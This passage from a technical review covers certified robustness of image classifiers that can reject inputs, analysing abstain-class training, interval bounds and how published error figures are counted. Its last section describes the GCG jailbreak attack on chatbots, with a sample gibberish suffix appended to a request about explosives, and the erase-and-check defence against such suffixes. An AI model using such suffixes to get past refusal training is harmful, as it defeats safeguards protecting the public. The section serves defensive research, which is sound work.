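The last two columns give accuracy among accepted inputs. In the first row, this accuracy is nearly five points higher with rejection by confidence because the network rejects a larger share of its mistakes than of its correct labels. If it loses 5% of its correct labels, the share of unperturbed images that are accepted and correctly labelled falls from 82.67% to 78.5%. Removing mistakes is a real benefit for attacked images. If the network also accepts 95% of its correct labels on those images, the share with an accepted wrong label falls from 46.4% to about 38%.

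The true-confidence figures are unattainable in use because calculating true confidence requires the correct label. The last row also shows that accuracy among accepted inputs can be high even when a network misclassifies almost every attacked image. The ordinary network labels only 22 of 10,000 attacked images correctly (0.22%). Selecting by true confidence keeps about 21 of them and rejects everything else, so accuracy among accepted images is 100%.

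Pang and colleagues use true confidence as a training target instead. They add a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the classifier's confidence by $A(x)$ and rejects inputs for which the product is low. Ideally, $A(x)$ is 1 when the predicted label is correct, and otherwise equals the correct label's probability divided by the confidence. If the classifier gives a wrong label 60% probability and the correct one 30%, the ideal $A(x)$ is 0.5, and the corrected confidence is 30%.

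If the ordinary confidence is above one half and $A(x)$ is ideal, the corrected confidence is above one half when the label is correct and below one half when it is wrong. Pang and colleagues prove that this separation still holds with small errors in $A(x)$ if the ordinary confidence is somewhat higher, for example above 52.6% for errors of up to 0.05. But checking the error also requires the correct label, and an attacker may be able to increase the error. The theorem therefore doesn't certify any input to a deployed classifier, and in their experiments only about half of the attacked images met its conditions.

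The measured improvement is small. For an adversarially trained network, using corrected confidence instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy among accepted images from 86.52% to 86.91% without an attack, and from 57.30% to 58.21% under attacks of size 8/255. These attacks targeted only the classifier. When Pang and colleagues also targeted the rejection rule, the ℓ2 size of a successful change rose from 0.87 to 3.28. But they required attacked images to get a higher corrected confidence than half of the training images, which is much harder than passing a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified images. An attacker who only needs to pass that threshold could probably use smaller changes.

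The choice of attack matters even more in their AutoAttack result, where rejection appears to raise accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and when it succeeds, it is not designed to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. Its successful images are therefore unusually easy to reject.

Pang and colleagues also compared confidence-calibrated training with TRADES, using ordinary confidence to reject inputs for both. The calibrated network seemed to do better than TRADES only at the larger perturbation size, with accuracies of 51.7% against 57.6% at 8/255 and 45.1% against 37.6% at 16/255. A stronger attack on the classifier widened the gap at 8/255 to 34.2% against 53.7%. Stutz and colleagues, whose attacks maximised confidence in wrong labels, found an accuracy of only 7.6% for their calibrated network at 0.06 (about 15/255) and 19.0%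 for a much larger TRADES network. The two studies used different networks and thresholds, but the calibrated network's lead at 16/255 probably comes from attacks that ignored its rejection rule.

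## One certified abstain class trained with the classifier

Stutz, Pang and their colleagues tested their networks only with attacks, which can miss harmful changes even when they take the rejection rule into account. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The network still classified a picture of an eight correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a change that made the network classify the picture as a two.

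Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, wanted a detector that comes with a proof, since adaptive attacks had broken most earlier ones. They added an abstain class to a classifier and trained both together, so that a verifier can certify how the network responds to every permitted change. Such a proof holds even if the attacker knows how the detector works, because it covers every change the attacker may make. However, the proof allows the network to reject an image, even one that nobody has changed.

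### Carrying intervals through the network

The verifier uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range containing every value it could take under attack.

The first ranges are those of the colour values, each of which can move by up to ε in either direction.

Most layers multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and add an offset. For these layers, it is easiest to describe each range by its centre μ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. If the layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the new centres and radii are

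$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius depends on absolute values because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does the most harm, so the effects add up whatever the signs of the weights.

Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The centre is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the unit's value lies between −0.2 and 0.8.

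An activation function usually follows. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier can apply it to both ends of the range, which here becomes 0 to 0.8. The verifier repeats these steps layer by layer until it has a range for every label's score. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

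The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide because the method treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0 and 0.8, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow any difference from −0.8 to 0.8. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

Gowal and colleagues avoid part of the error in the last layer by bounding the difference between two scores directly, instead of subtracting one score's range from the other's. They can do this because each score is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so the difference is too.

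Intervals are too crude for most ordinary networks, but training that penalises bad bounds can adapt a network to them. With such training, Gowal and colleagues reduced the best verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. They measured this with a slow, exact solver that had a time limit for each image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, a follow-up by Sheikholeslami, Kolter and two others, lists the method's verified error as 68.44%. If that figure comes from the same network and from intervals alone, the exact solver certified only about half a percent more of the images.

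### The ordinary and the relaxed condition

Let $z_k(x')$ be the network's score for label $k$ on a perturbed image $x'$, and let $y$ be the correct label. An ordinary certificate requires the correct label to beat every other label throughout the permitted region:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(z_y(x') - z_k(x')\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k \ne y$$

With an abstain class, whose score is $z_\bot$, it is enough if either the correct label or the abstain class beats every wrong label:

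$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \max\big(z_y(x') - z_k(x'),\; z_\bot(x') - z_k(x')\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k \notin \{y, \bot\}$$

Suppose there is one wrong label, and the verifier has found these ranges:

| Output | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong label | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Abstain class | 2.5 | 4 | 3.2 |

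The ordinary check subtracts the highest score of the wrong label from the lowest score of the correct one, and fails because 1 − 2 = −1. The relaxed check can use the abstain class in place of the correct label. It passes because 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so no permitted change can make the network output the wrong label.

A network is safe on an image if it labels some perturbed versions correctly and rejects the others, but a check that uses a separate range for each score can fail to show this. Suppose a value $h$ in the last hidden layer can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the correct label's score is $h$, the abstain score is $2-h$, and the wrong label's score is always 0.5. The correct label's score and the abstain score can each drop to 0, so the check fails by 0.5. But the higher of the two is always at least 1, so the wrong label never has the highest score.

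The verifier can detect this by looking for a weighted average of the two scores that always stays above the wrong label's score:

$$\eta\, z_y(x') + (1-\eta)\, z_\bot(x') - z_k(x') \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

If the average is above the wrong label's score, at least one of the two scores is too. With equal weights, the average in this example is always 1, and the check passes by 0.5. According to the follow-up, Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the best weight $\eta$ exactly by sorting and comparing a finite number of values.

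These checks need the correct label, so they are run during evaluation on labelled data. In use, the network runs once on each image and outputs the label or rejection with the highest score. This takes much less computation than Wong and Kolter's detector, which has to attempt a proof for every image.

### A certificate for an image the network rejects

The last column of the table shows the drawback of the relaxed condition. All three scores lie within their ranges, so the certificate is valid, but the network rejects the unperturbed image because the abstain score is the highest.

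If $f(x)$ is the network's output, the two certificates prove different things about the unperturbed image $x$:

$$\text{ordinary: } f(x) = y \qquad\qquad \text{relaxed: } f(x) \in \{y, \bot\}$$

The relaxed certificate proves that the classifier won't give the unperturbed image a wrong label, but the classifier may still wrongly reject the image. The third guarantee, that a certificate proves the unperturbed label correct, therefore no longer holds.

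The effect on published results depends on how researchers count such images. Sheikholeslami and colleagues report natural error and provable robust error separately. The follow-up defines standard accuracy as the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly, so a false rejection counts towards the standard error. It counts an image as verified if the network is certain to either label it correctly or reject it, even when the image is unperturbed. The image in the example therefore adds to the standard error but not to the verified error, which uses the loose count.

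*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) likewise lists the method among those that treat rejecting any perturbed input as a valid decision. Being on that list doesn't determine how to count unperturbed inputs, because Tramèr is also on it and uses the strict count.

A developer can't always restore the correct label by lowering the network's abstain scores. In the example, subtracting 1.3 from every abstain score lowers the unperturbed image's score to 1.9, and the network then labels that image correctly. But the lowest abstain score falls to 1.2, which is below the wrong label's highest score of 2, so the certificate no longer holds. Accepting the image requires a reduction of more than 1.2, but the certificate holds only for reductions of up to 0.5.

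The method doesn't provide the other two guarantees either. Joint training changes the whole network, so accepted images may get different labels than an ordinary classifier would give them. The method also doesn't set a threshold to accept a chosen share of unperturbed images. It rejects an image when the abstain class scores higher than every label, so the rate of false rejections depends on the training.

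### The three parts of the training loss

Let $\ell(x, c) = -\log p_c(x)$ be the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives output $c$ a high probability. The follow-up describes the loss that Sheikholeslami and colleagues used as a sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{natural}}$$

For a single image, the parts are

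$$L_{\text{robust}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y)$$

$$L_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \min\big(\ell(x+\delta, y),\, \ell(x+\delta, \bot)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{natural}} = \ell(x, y)$$

The robust part rewards the network only for labelling every perturbed version correctly. The abstain part accepts either a correct label or a rejection. The natural part covers only the unperturbed image and accepts only the correct label.

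In the example, scores of 2, 1 and 3.2 correspond to probabilities of about 21% for the correct label, 8% for the wrong one and 71% for rejection. At the unperturbed image, the natural loss is 1.54 because the correct label has a low probability. The minimum inside the abstain part is 0.35 because rejection has a high probability. Training on the natural part would push the network to accept this image, whereas training on the abstain part would push it to reject the image with more certainty.

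A larger $\lambda_1$ therefore encourages the network to use the abstain class more. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, nothing in the loss rewards rejection, and the method becomes much like plain interval training, which also combines a worst-case loss with an ordinary one. A larger $\lambda_2$ puts more weight on labeling unperturbed images correctly. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, training approaches that of an ordinary classifier with no protection. Even with $\lambda_2 = 0$, the robust part of the loss encourages correct labels for unperturbed images, because leaving an image unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations.

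The text of the follow-up says that larger values of $\lambda_2$ correspond to more robust networks. This conflicts with the paper's formula, in which $\lambda_2$ multiplies the natural loss. The text may refer to the other weight, or the experiments may have used a different arrangement of the terms.

Laidlaw and Feizi's CARL multiplies the two losses instead of taking the smaller one. More importantly, CARL trains on images found by an attack. Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead use interval bounds to put an upper bound on the worst case, so training improves the same kind of bound later used in the certificate.

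These bounds are very loose at the start of training, so Gowal and colleagues found they had to start at a perturbation size of zero and raise it slowly. They also started with all the weight on unperturbed images and gradually moved half of it to the worst case. Training at a slightly larger size than the test size helped too. The CIFAR-10 networks below were trained at 8.8/255 for tests at 8/255, and at 17.8/255 for tests at 16/255.

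### CIFAR-10 at two perturbation sizes

Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that their method beats plain interval training, especially at large perturbation sizes. The table compares the two methods, and its figures for plain interval training come from the follow-up.

| Test size | Training | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Plain intervals | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | With abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
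| 16/255 | Plain intervals | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | With abstain class | 66.37% | 67.92% |

At 8/255, adding the abstain class gives certificates to 481 more of the 10,000 test images, but 509 fewer get the correct label without an attack. At 16/255, 1,020 more images get a certificate and 260 more get the correct label without an attack. The verified error with the abstain class at 16/255 is lower than the standard error of plain interval training at that size.

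Part of the gain at 8/255 could come from giving up accuracy on unperturbed images. The follow-up also lists a stronger training method without an abstain class, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds. Its standard errors at 8/255 and 16/255 are 54.02% and 66.06%, and its verified errors are 66.94% and 76.80%. Training with the abstain class gives a verified error 3.3 points lower at 8/255 and 8.9 points lower at 16/255, with only slightly higher standard error.

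All these networks label unperturbed images poorly. By comparison, the adversarially trained network tested by Dong and colleagues has an error of 12.7% on such images, but it has no certificate.

The two rows for each method also describe two separately trained networks, so they are not two points on one robustness curve. A certificate at 16/255 also holds at 8/255, so the abstain network trained for the larger size has a verified error of at most 67.92% at the smaller one. But a certificate at 8/255 may not hold at 16/255, so the 63.63% figure doesn't show how the network trained for 8/255 would do at the larger size.

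### The same results under the strict count

To convert the loose count into the strict one, we have to add the images that have a certificate but that the network rejects without an attack:

$$\text{strict verified error} = \text{loose verified error} + \Pr\big[\,\text{certified and } f(x) = \bot\,\big]$$

For plain interval training, the extra term is zero because that network can't reject. At 8/255, the abstain class loses its advantage if more than 4.81% of all test images are both certified and rejected. At 16/255, the threshold is 10.20%.

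The standard error combines false rejections with wrong labels, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the network exceeds either limit, though they do contain one hint. At 16/255, the abstain network labels 33.63% of unperturbed images correctly and has certificates for 32.08%. If every certified image were also correctly labelled, about 95% of the correctly labelled images would have a certificate, compared with 71% for plain interval training. Such a high share is possible because an abstain class makes certification easier, but the ratio would also be high if many of the certificates belonged to rejected images.

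An evaluator could find the missing number by running the network once on each certified image. The method's advantage might remain almost intact, or much of it might have come from rejecting unperturbed images.

### Why the advantage grows with size

In a one-dimensional example, a cat is at position 0 and a dog is at position 1. If an attacker can move each by up to 0.4, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5 is always right, so an abstain class adds nothing. If the attacker can move each by up to 0.6, both can reach every point between 0.4 and 0.6, where either label is wrong for one of them. A network with an abstain class can reject every input in that range and still label both animals correctly at their original positions.

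Larger perturbations widen the zone, so the abstain class must cover more inputs. Once the attacker can move the cat by 1, the cat can reach the dog's original position. The network is then safe for the cat only if it doesn't answer "dog" there, and the easiest way to ensure that is to reject the unperturbed dog. The loose count treats this as a success for both animals, so the false rejection of the dog appears only in the standard error.

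The permitted regions around CIFAR-10 images of different classes don't overlap at 16/255. They begin to overlap at about 27/255, according to the distances measured by Yang and colleagues. But interval bounds include combinations of values that no attacker could produce, and trained networks separate the classes much less precisely than the best possible classifier. Similar conflicts therefore probably arise during certified training at smaller perturbation sizes.

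The results fit this explanation. When the test size doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, the standard error of plain interval training rises by 18.5 points and its verified error by 9.7. With the abstain class, they rise by 10.8 and 4.3 points. Plain training has to keep each image's label fixed over a much larger region, which seems to make the network worse at telling even unperturbed images apart. The abstain class relaxes that requirement. The benefit is limited, however. Tramèr points out that the method's provable error on CIFAR-10 is within three points of what he could derive from a classifier certified at half the perturbation size.

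### MNIST at 0.4

On MNIST, the follow-up compares the methods at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.4. This is slightly more than half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between digits with different labels, so the closest such pairs can be perturbed into the same image.

| Training | Standard error | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.91% | 11.35% |
| Plain intervals | 2.27% | 6.68% |
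| With abstain class | 4.74% | 4.15% |

Compared with plain intervals, the abstain class reduces the reported attack success by 2.53 percentage points (253 of 10,000 digits) but raises the standard error on unperturbed digits by 2.47 points (247 digits).

The last column may mix two kinds of measurement. Its heading refers to an attack with 100 gradient steps, but the corresponding CIFAR-10 column gives 63.63% for the abstain class, which is its verified error. If 4.15% is also a verified error, comparing it with figures from an attack puts the abstain class at a disadvantage.

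Under either reading, the abstain network appears to have a lower error under attack (4.15%) than without one (4.74%), which is possible only under the loose count. If the attack column includes digits that the network mislabels without any change, the network mislabels at most 4.15% of unperturbed digits and must reject at least another 0.59%, or 59 of the 10,000. Under the strict count, its robust error is at least 4.74%, which reduces its lead over the reported figure for plain intervals from 2.53 points to at most 1.94.

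## Several abstain classes and a verified error below the standard error

The network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues has one output for all the inputs it rejects. The follow-up by Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami, Razaviyayn and Kolter, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gives the network several such outputs, called abstain classes. Their CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 16/255 has a verified error of 62.81% and a standard error of 66.25%, so it appears to make fewer errors under any attack within that limit than on unperturbed images.

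### Why one abstain class can be too few

Each score in the last layer is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before. The abstain class therefore scores higher than a given label only on one side of a flat boundary in the space of those values. If harmful inputs lie on several sides of the normal ones, one boundary can't separate the two groups.

Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this on a number line. One third of the inputs are real and cluster around 0. The other two thirds are adversarial, half of them clustered around −10 and half around 10. A detector with no hidden layers and one abstain class accepts an input $x$ if

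$$w_r x + b_r > w_a x + b_a$$

where $r$ stands for "real" and $a$ for "abstain". This amounts to a single threshold. Baharlouei and colleagues put the best threshold at 5, which catches the adversarial inputs on the right, misses those on the left, and gives an error of about 0.34. Rejecting every input would do very slightly better, with an error of exactly one third.

With two abstain classes, the score for "real" can be a constant 5 and the abstain scores can be $x$ and $-x$, so the detector accepts only inputs between −5 and 5. Baharlouei and colleagues state that this brings the error below 0.1, and the exact value is about 0.0045.

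### Why an extra layer is no substitute

A network with one abstain class and an extra layer can give exactly the same answers as a network with several abstain classes. The extra layer keeps only the highest abstain score. But interval bounds become looser with every layer, so the same answers are harder to certify.

In the earlier example with a value $h$ between 0 and 2, suppose the scores $h$ and $2-h$ belong to two abstain classes, while the correct label always scores 0 and the wrong label 0.5. One abstain score is always at least 1, so the network never outputs the wrong label. An extra layer would receive a separate range for each abstain score, both from 0 to 2, and these ranges guarantee only that the higher score is at least 0. This bound is below 0.5, so the check fails.

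Baharlouei and colleagues compared two equivalent networks of this kind on 400 points in a plane. Interval bounds failed to certify 13 points for the two-layer network and 21 for the three-layer one. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shallow networks with several abstain classes also did better than networks with an extra layer, although the deeper networks could represent everything the shallow ones could.

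### A certificate from a weighted mixture

Let $a_1, \dots, a_M$ be the abstain classes and let $a_0$ stand for the correct label. The network is safe against a wrong label $k$ if, for every permitted change, at least one of these $M+1$ outputs scores as high as $k$:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{m} \big(z_{a_m}(x') - z_k(x')\big) \ge 0$$

The highest of several scores is also the highest weighted average anyone can form from them, because all the weight can go to the top score. The maximum over outputs can therefore become a maximum over weights $\eta_0, \dots, \eta_M$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum then gives a lower bound:

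$$\min_{x'} \max_{\eta} \Big(\sum_m \eta_m z_{a_m}(x') - z_k(x')\Big) \;\ge\; \max_{\eta} \min_{x'} \Big(\sum_m \eta_m z_{a_m}(x') - z_k(x')\Big)$$

On the left, the weights may differ for each perturbed image, while on the right one set of weights has to work for all of them. The right side is therefore a harder test, so an image that passes it is safe, but an image that fails may be safe too.

The right-hand side is much easier to compute. The verifier replaces the set of permitted images with the ranges that interval bounds give for the values in the last hidden layer. For fixed weights, the expression in brackets is a weighted sum of those values. To minimize it, the verifier sets each value with a positive coefficient to the lower end of its range and each value with a negative coefficient to the upper end.

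The verifier still has to find good weights. It starts from some mixture, finds the worst case $h^*$ for that mixture, and moves weight towards the outputs that do well there:

$$\eta_m^{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta_m\, e^{2\nu g_m}}{\sum_j \eta_j\, e^{2\nu g_j}}, \qquad g_m = z_{a_m}(h^*) - z_k(h^*)$$

Here $g_m$ is the lead of output $m$ over the wrong label in the worst case, and $\nu$ sets the step size.

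In the example above, suppose the weights start at 20% for the correct label, 60% for the first abstain class and 20% for the second. The average is $0.4 + 0.4h$, which is lowest at $h = 0$, and the check fails by 0.1. There, the second abstain class is 1.5 above the wrong label, and the other two outputs are each 0.5 below it. One update with $2\nu = 0.5$ changes the weights to about 15%, 45% and 40%, and the check then passes by about 0.3.

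Stopping the search early can't produce a false certificate, because any weights that pass the test are a valid proof. The weights must all start above zero, since the update only multiplies them. The paper's pseudocode starts the abstain weights at zero and reverses the sign in the exponent. Both are probably misprints, because the derivation in the paper's appendix leads to the formula given here. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of abstain classes, whereas the exact method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues handles only one abstain class.

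### Splitting the problem with β-CROWN

Interval bounds are fast enough to use during training, but they cannot verify many inputs that are robust. Baharlouei and colleagues also checked the finished networks with β-CROWN, a slower verifier that divides the problem into cases.

ReLU units make verification difficult. If a unit's input stays on one side of zero, its output is either always zero or always equal to the input, and the verifier needs no approximation. If the input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the verifier can divide the permitted changes into those that make the input negative and those that make it positive, and it again needs no approximation for the unit within each case.

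Twenty such units can produce more than a million cases, so β-CROWN can't always examine them all. It first splits the units whose ranges extend furthest below zero and approximates the rest with straight lines. Two sets of adjustable numbers, α and β, tighten the resulting bound. The α values set the slopes of the lines, and the β values account for the limits that define each case. Baharlouei and colleagues adjust the mixture weights η together with α and β. Every allowed choice of α, β and η gives a valid bound, but some choices give tighter bounds than others.

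### When the abstain classes collapse together

Adding abstain classes doesn't guarantee that the network will use them. In the number-line example, suppose both abstain scores start as $x$. Both classes then reject inputs on the right, and the one with the lower threshold makes the other redundant. No small change to either class would catch the adversarial inputs on the left, so training can settle at an error of about 0.34, as if there were only one abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues call this problem "model degeneracy".

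The same problem appeared in the shallow CIFAR-10 networks. Performance improved as the number of abstain classes rose from one to four, but declined beyond four and was worse with ten than with one.

They therefore added a penalty for idle classes to the search for the mixture weights:

$$\mu \sum_m \max\left(0,\; \frac{\gamma}{M+1} - \bar\eta_m\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\eta_m$ is the average weight of output $m$ over a batch of images and all their wrong labels, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. For $K$ ordinary labels, the paper recommends $\gamma = 1/(K+M)$. With ten labels and ten abstain classes, the formula as printed penalises a class only if its average weight is below about 0.5%. This discourages leaving a class unused but doesn't require the classes to be used equally. With the penalty, performance stayed nearly constant between 4 and 20 abstain classes, so developers can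 use as many abstain classes as labels instead of tuning the number.

The penalty doesn't discourage false rejections, since it acts on the weights used in certificates regardless of whether the network accepts the unperturbed image. The abstain part of the training loss doesn't discourage them either, because Baharlouei and colleagues exclude the abstain scores from the scores that have to be beaten.

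### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares networks that have one abstain class with networks that have several. As in the earlier experiments, Baharlouei and colleagues trained at slightly larger perturbation sizes than they tested.

| Test size | Network | Verifier | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | One abstain class | Intervals | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several | Intervals | 56.72% | 61.45% |
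| 8/255 | Several | β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | Intervals | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | Intervals | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several | β-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

Baharlouei and colleagues claim an improvement of more than five percentage points over a single abstain class on CIFAR-10. With the same verifier, the improvement is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. It exceeds five points only when the network with several abstain classes also gets a better verifier, β-CROWN. β-CROWN would probably help the single-class network too, since it raised verified accuracy by one to two points in tests on shallow networks.

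The extra classes change accuracy on unperturbed images only slightly. At 8/255, 218 more of the 10,000 test images get a certificate under interval bounds, but 112 fewer get the correct label without an attack. At 16/255, 335 more get a certificate and 12 more get the correct label.

### How verified error can fall below standard error

Verified error can't fall below standard error for an ordinary classifier, but it can when a certificate allows rejection.

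At 16/255, β-CROWN certifies 37.19% of the images for the network with several abstain classes, but the network labels only 33.75% correctly without an attack. At least 3.44% of the images, or 344 of the 10,000, therefore have a certificate but not a correct label. The certificate rules out a wrong label, so the network must be rejecting these images even when they are unperturbed. Interval bounds alone prove that there are at least 168 such images.

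Baharlouei and colleagues also plot how unperturbed and adversarial images are distributed over the abstain classes of a shallow CIFAR-10 network at 16/255. The plot confirms that the network assigns some unperturbed images to these classes.

The figure of 344 is a minimum. It would be exact only if the network had a certificate for every image it labels correctly, which is unlikely. Without an abstain class, the networks trained for 16/255 had certificates for about 70% of the images they labelled correctly. The table shows how the results for 10,000 images would change if that percentage also applied here.

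| | All correctly labelled images certified | 70% of them certified |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and correctly labelled | 3,375 | 2,363 |
| Certified but rejected without an attack | 344 | 1,356 |
| Verified error, loose count | 62.81% | 62.81% |
| Verified error, strict count | 66.25% | 76.4% |

Under the strict count, the abstain network's error can't be below its standard error of 66.25%. The best detector-free network in the paper's comparison at this size has a verified error of 76.80% and nearly the same standard error, 66.06%. The abstain network therefore leads by at most 10.6 points under the strict count, compared with 14.0 points under the loose count. If the 70% figure applied, the lead would almost disappear. The true share is probably higher, though, because abstain classes make certification easier.

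At 8/255, the verified error of 57.55% is slightly above the standard error, so these totals don't prove that the network rejects any certified image. The network labels 43.28% of the images correctly, and β-CROWN certifies 42.45%. If the network rejected none of the certified images, about 98% of its correctly labelled images would have certificates, which would be remarkably high.

### Current certified training without a detector

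Certified training has improved since the baselines in these comparisons. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that early methods trained only on guaranteed bounds, which made networks easy to certify but inaccurate. Newer methods combine such bounds with attacks during training and rely on verifiers like β-CROWN to certify the networks afterwards.

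De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher, which is a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. The new network, the student, learns to produce similar internal features while also keeping its interval bounds tight. Melis and colleagues use a teacher in a simpler way in their method, AD-CERT. The student sees an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unperturbed image $x$:

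$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the worst-case loss under interval bounds. α (unrelated to the α in β-CROWN) balances these two terms.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher labelled 73.55% of unperturbed images correctly and had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The student labelled 53.69% of unperturbed images correctly, and the verifier certified 35.84% of them all. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, so a better verifier could certify at most another 0.85% of the images.

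The next table converts the accuracies reported by Melis and colleagues into errors. SortNet is a network designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs, which makes certificates easier to obtain.

| Method at 8/255 | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% (loose count) |
| SortNet | 45.16% | 59.61% |
| AD-CERT | 46.31% | 64.16% |
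| CC-Dist | 44.87% | 64.48% |
| Plain interval training, newer results | 51.49% | 64.72% |

The last row shows how much the baselines have moved. Baharlouei and colleagues list plain interval training at 68.44%, nearly four points worse.

The abstain network still has the lowest verified error, but its standard error is more than ten points above those of SortNet, AD-CERT and CC-Dist. These three can't reject inputs, so their figures are the same under both counts. To match SortNet under the strict count, the abstain network would need certificates for 93% of the images it labels correctly, while SortNet has them for 74% of its own. To match AD-CERT, it would need certificates for 83%, while AD-CERT has them for 67%. The abstain network's lead at 8/255 therefore probably depends on the loose count, at least against SortNet.

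The order of the detector-free methods also changes with perturbation size. At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.39% of the images and AD-CERT 35.84%. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% and SortNet 56.94%. Developers train a separate network for each size, so the ranking of the methods reverses, but this doesn't show that the robustness curves of two individual networks cross.

Melis and colleagues test CIFAR-10 only at 2/255 and 8/255, which they describe as the practice in recent work. They therefore provide no modern comparison at 16/255, where several abstain classes gave the larger advantage over older methods.

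## A certified filter for language-model prompts

The detectors described so far look for signs that someone has altered an input, or reject inputs near which a wrong label is possible. A filter for a language model can instead look for harmful requests, whether altered or not. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents such a filter, erase-and-check, with a certificate against text added to a harmful request. The certificate doesn't weaken detection of harmful prompts, but the filter rejects more harmless ones as the certificate covers longer additions.

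Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around this training. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a request. The string usually looks like gibberish. With strings of only 20 tokens, the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5.

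Perturbation size here is the number of tokens the attacker adds. Limits on image perturbations usually keep the change hard to see, but someone attacking a chatbot writes the whole prompt and doesn't need to hide the change from anyone, so the added suffix can even be longer than the request.

### Erasing tokens from the end

Erase-and-check needs a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to a chosen maximum of $d$ erased tokens. If the filter labels any of these $d+1$ texts harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

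In one of the paper's examples, an attacker asks how to make an explosive and adds six tokens, "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". With $d = 10$, the procedure checks ten shortened prompts, and the sixth is the request without the added tokens. The attack fails if the filter flags that prompt as harmful, even if it misses the others.

The proof is equally short. Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags prompt $P$ and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i(P)$ be $P$ without its last $i$ tokens. Erase-and-check outputs

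$$\text{EC}_d(P) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} h\big(E_i(P)\big)$$

If an attacker adds a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, then removing $|\alpha|$ tokens gives back $P$. That text is among those checked, so

$$\text{EC}_d(P + \alpha) \;\ge\; h\big(E_{|\alpha|}(P+\alpha)\big) = h(P)$$

A harmful prompt that the filter flags on its own therefore stays flagged when any such suffix is added. If the filter's answers are partly random, the same argument shows that the probability of rejecting $P$ with such a suffix is at least the probability that the filter flags $P$ alone.

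The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, whereas the image certificates above required tracking ranges of values through a network. An evaluator only has to run the filter on unperturbed harmful prompts and count how many it flags.

The guarantee does depend on a single flag being enough for rejection. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same texts. If the filter flags $s$ of the texts made from an unperturbed harmful prompt, they prove that a majority vote can guarantee detection only for suffixes of at most

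$$\min\big(s-1,\; \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\big)$$

tokens. With $d = 20$ and 15 flagged texts, that is at most 10 tokens. Erase-and-check covers all 20 as long as the filter flags the complete request.

### Harmful and harmless prompts with nothing added

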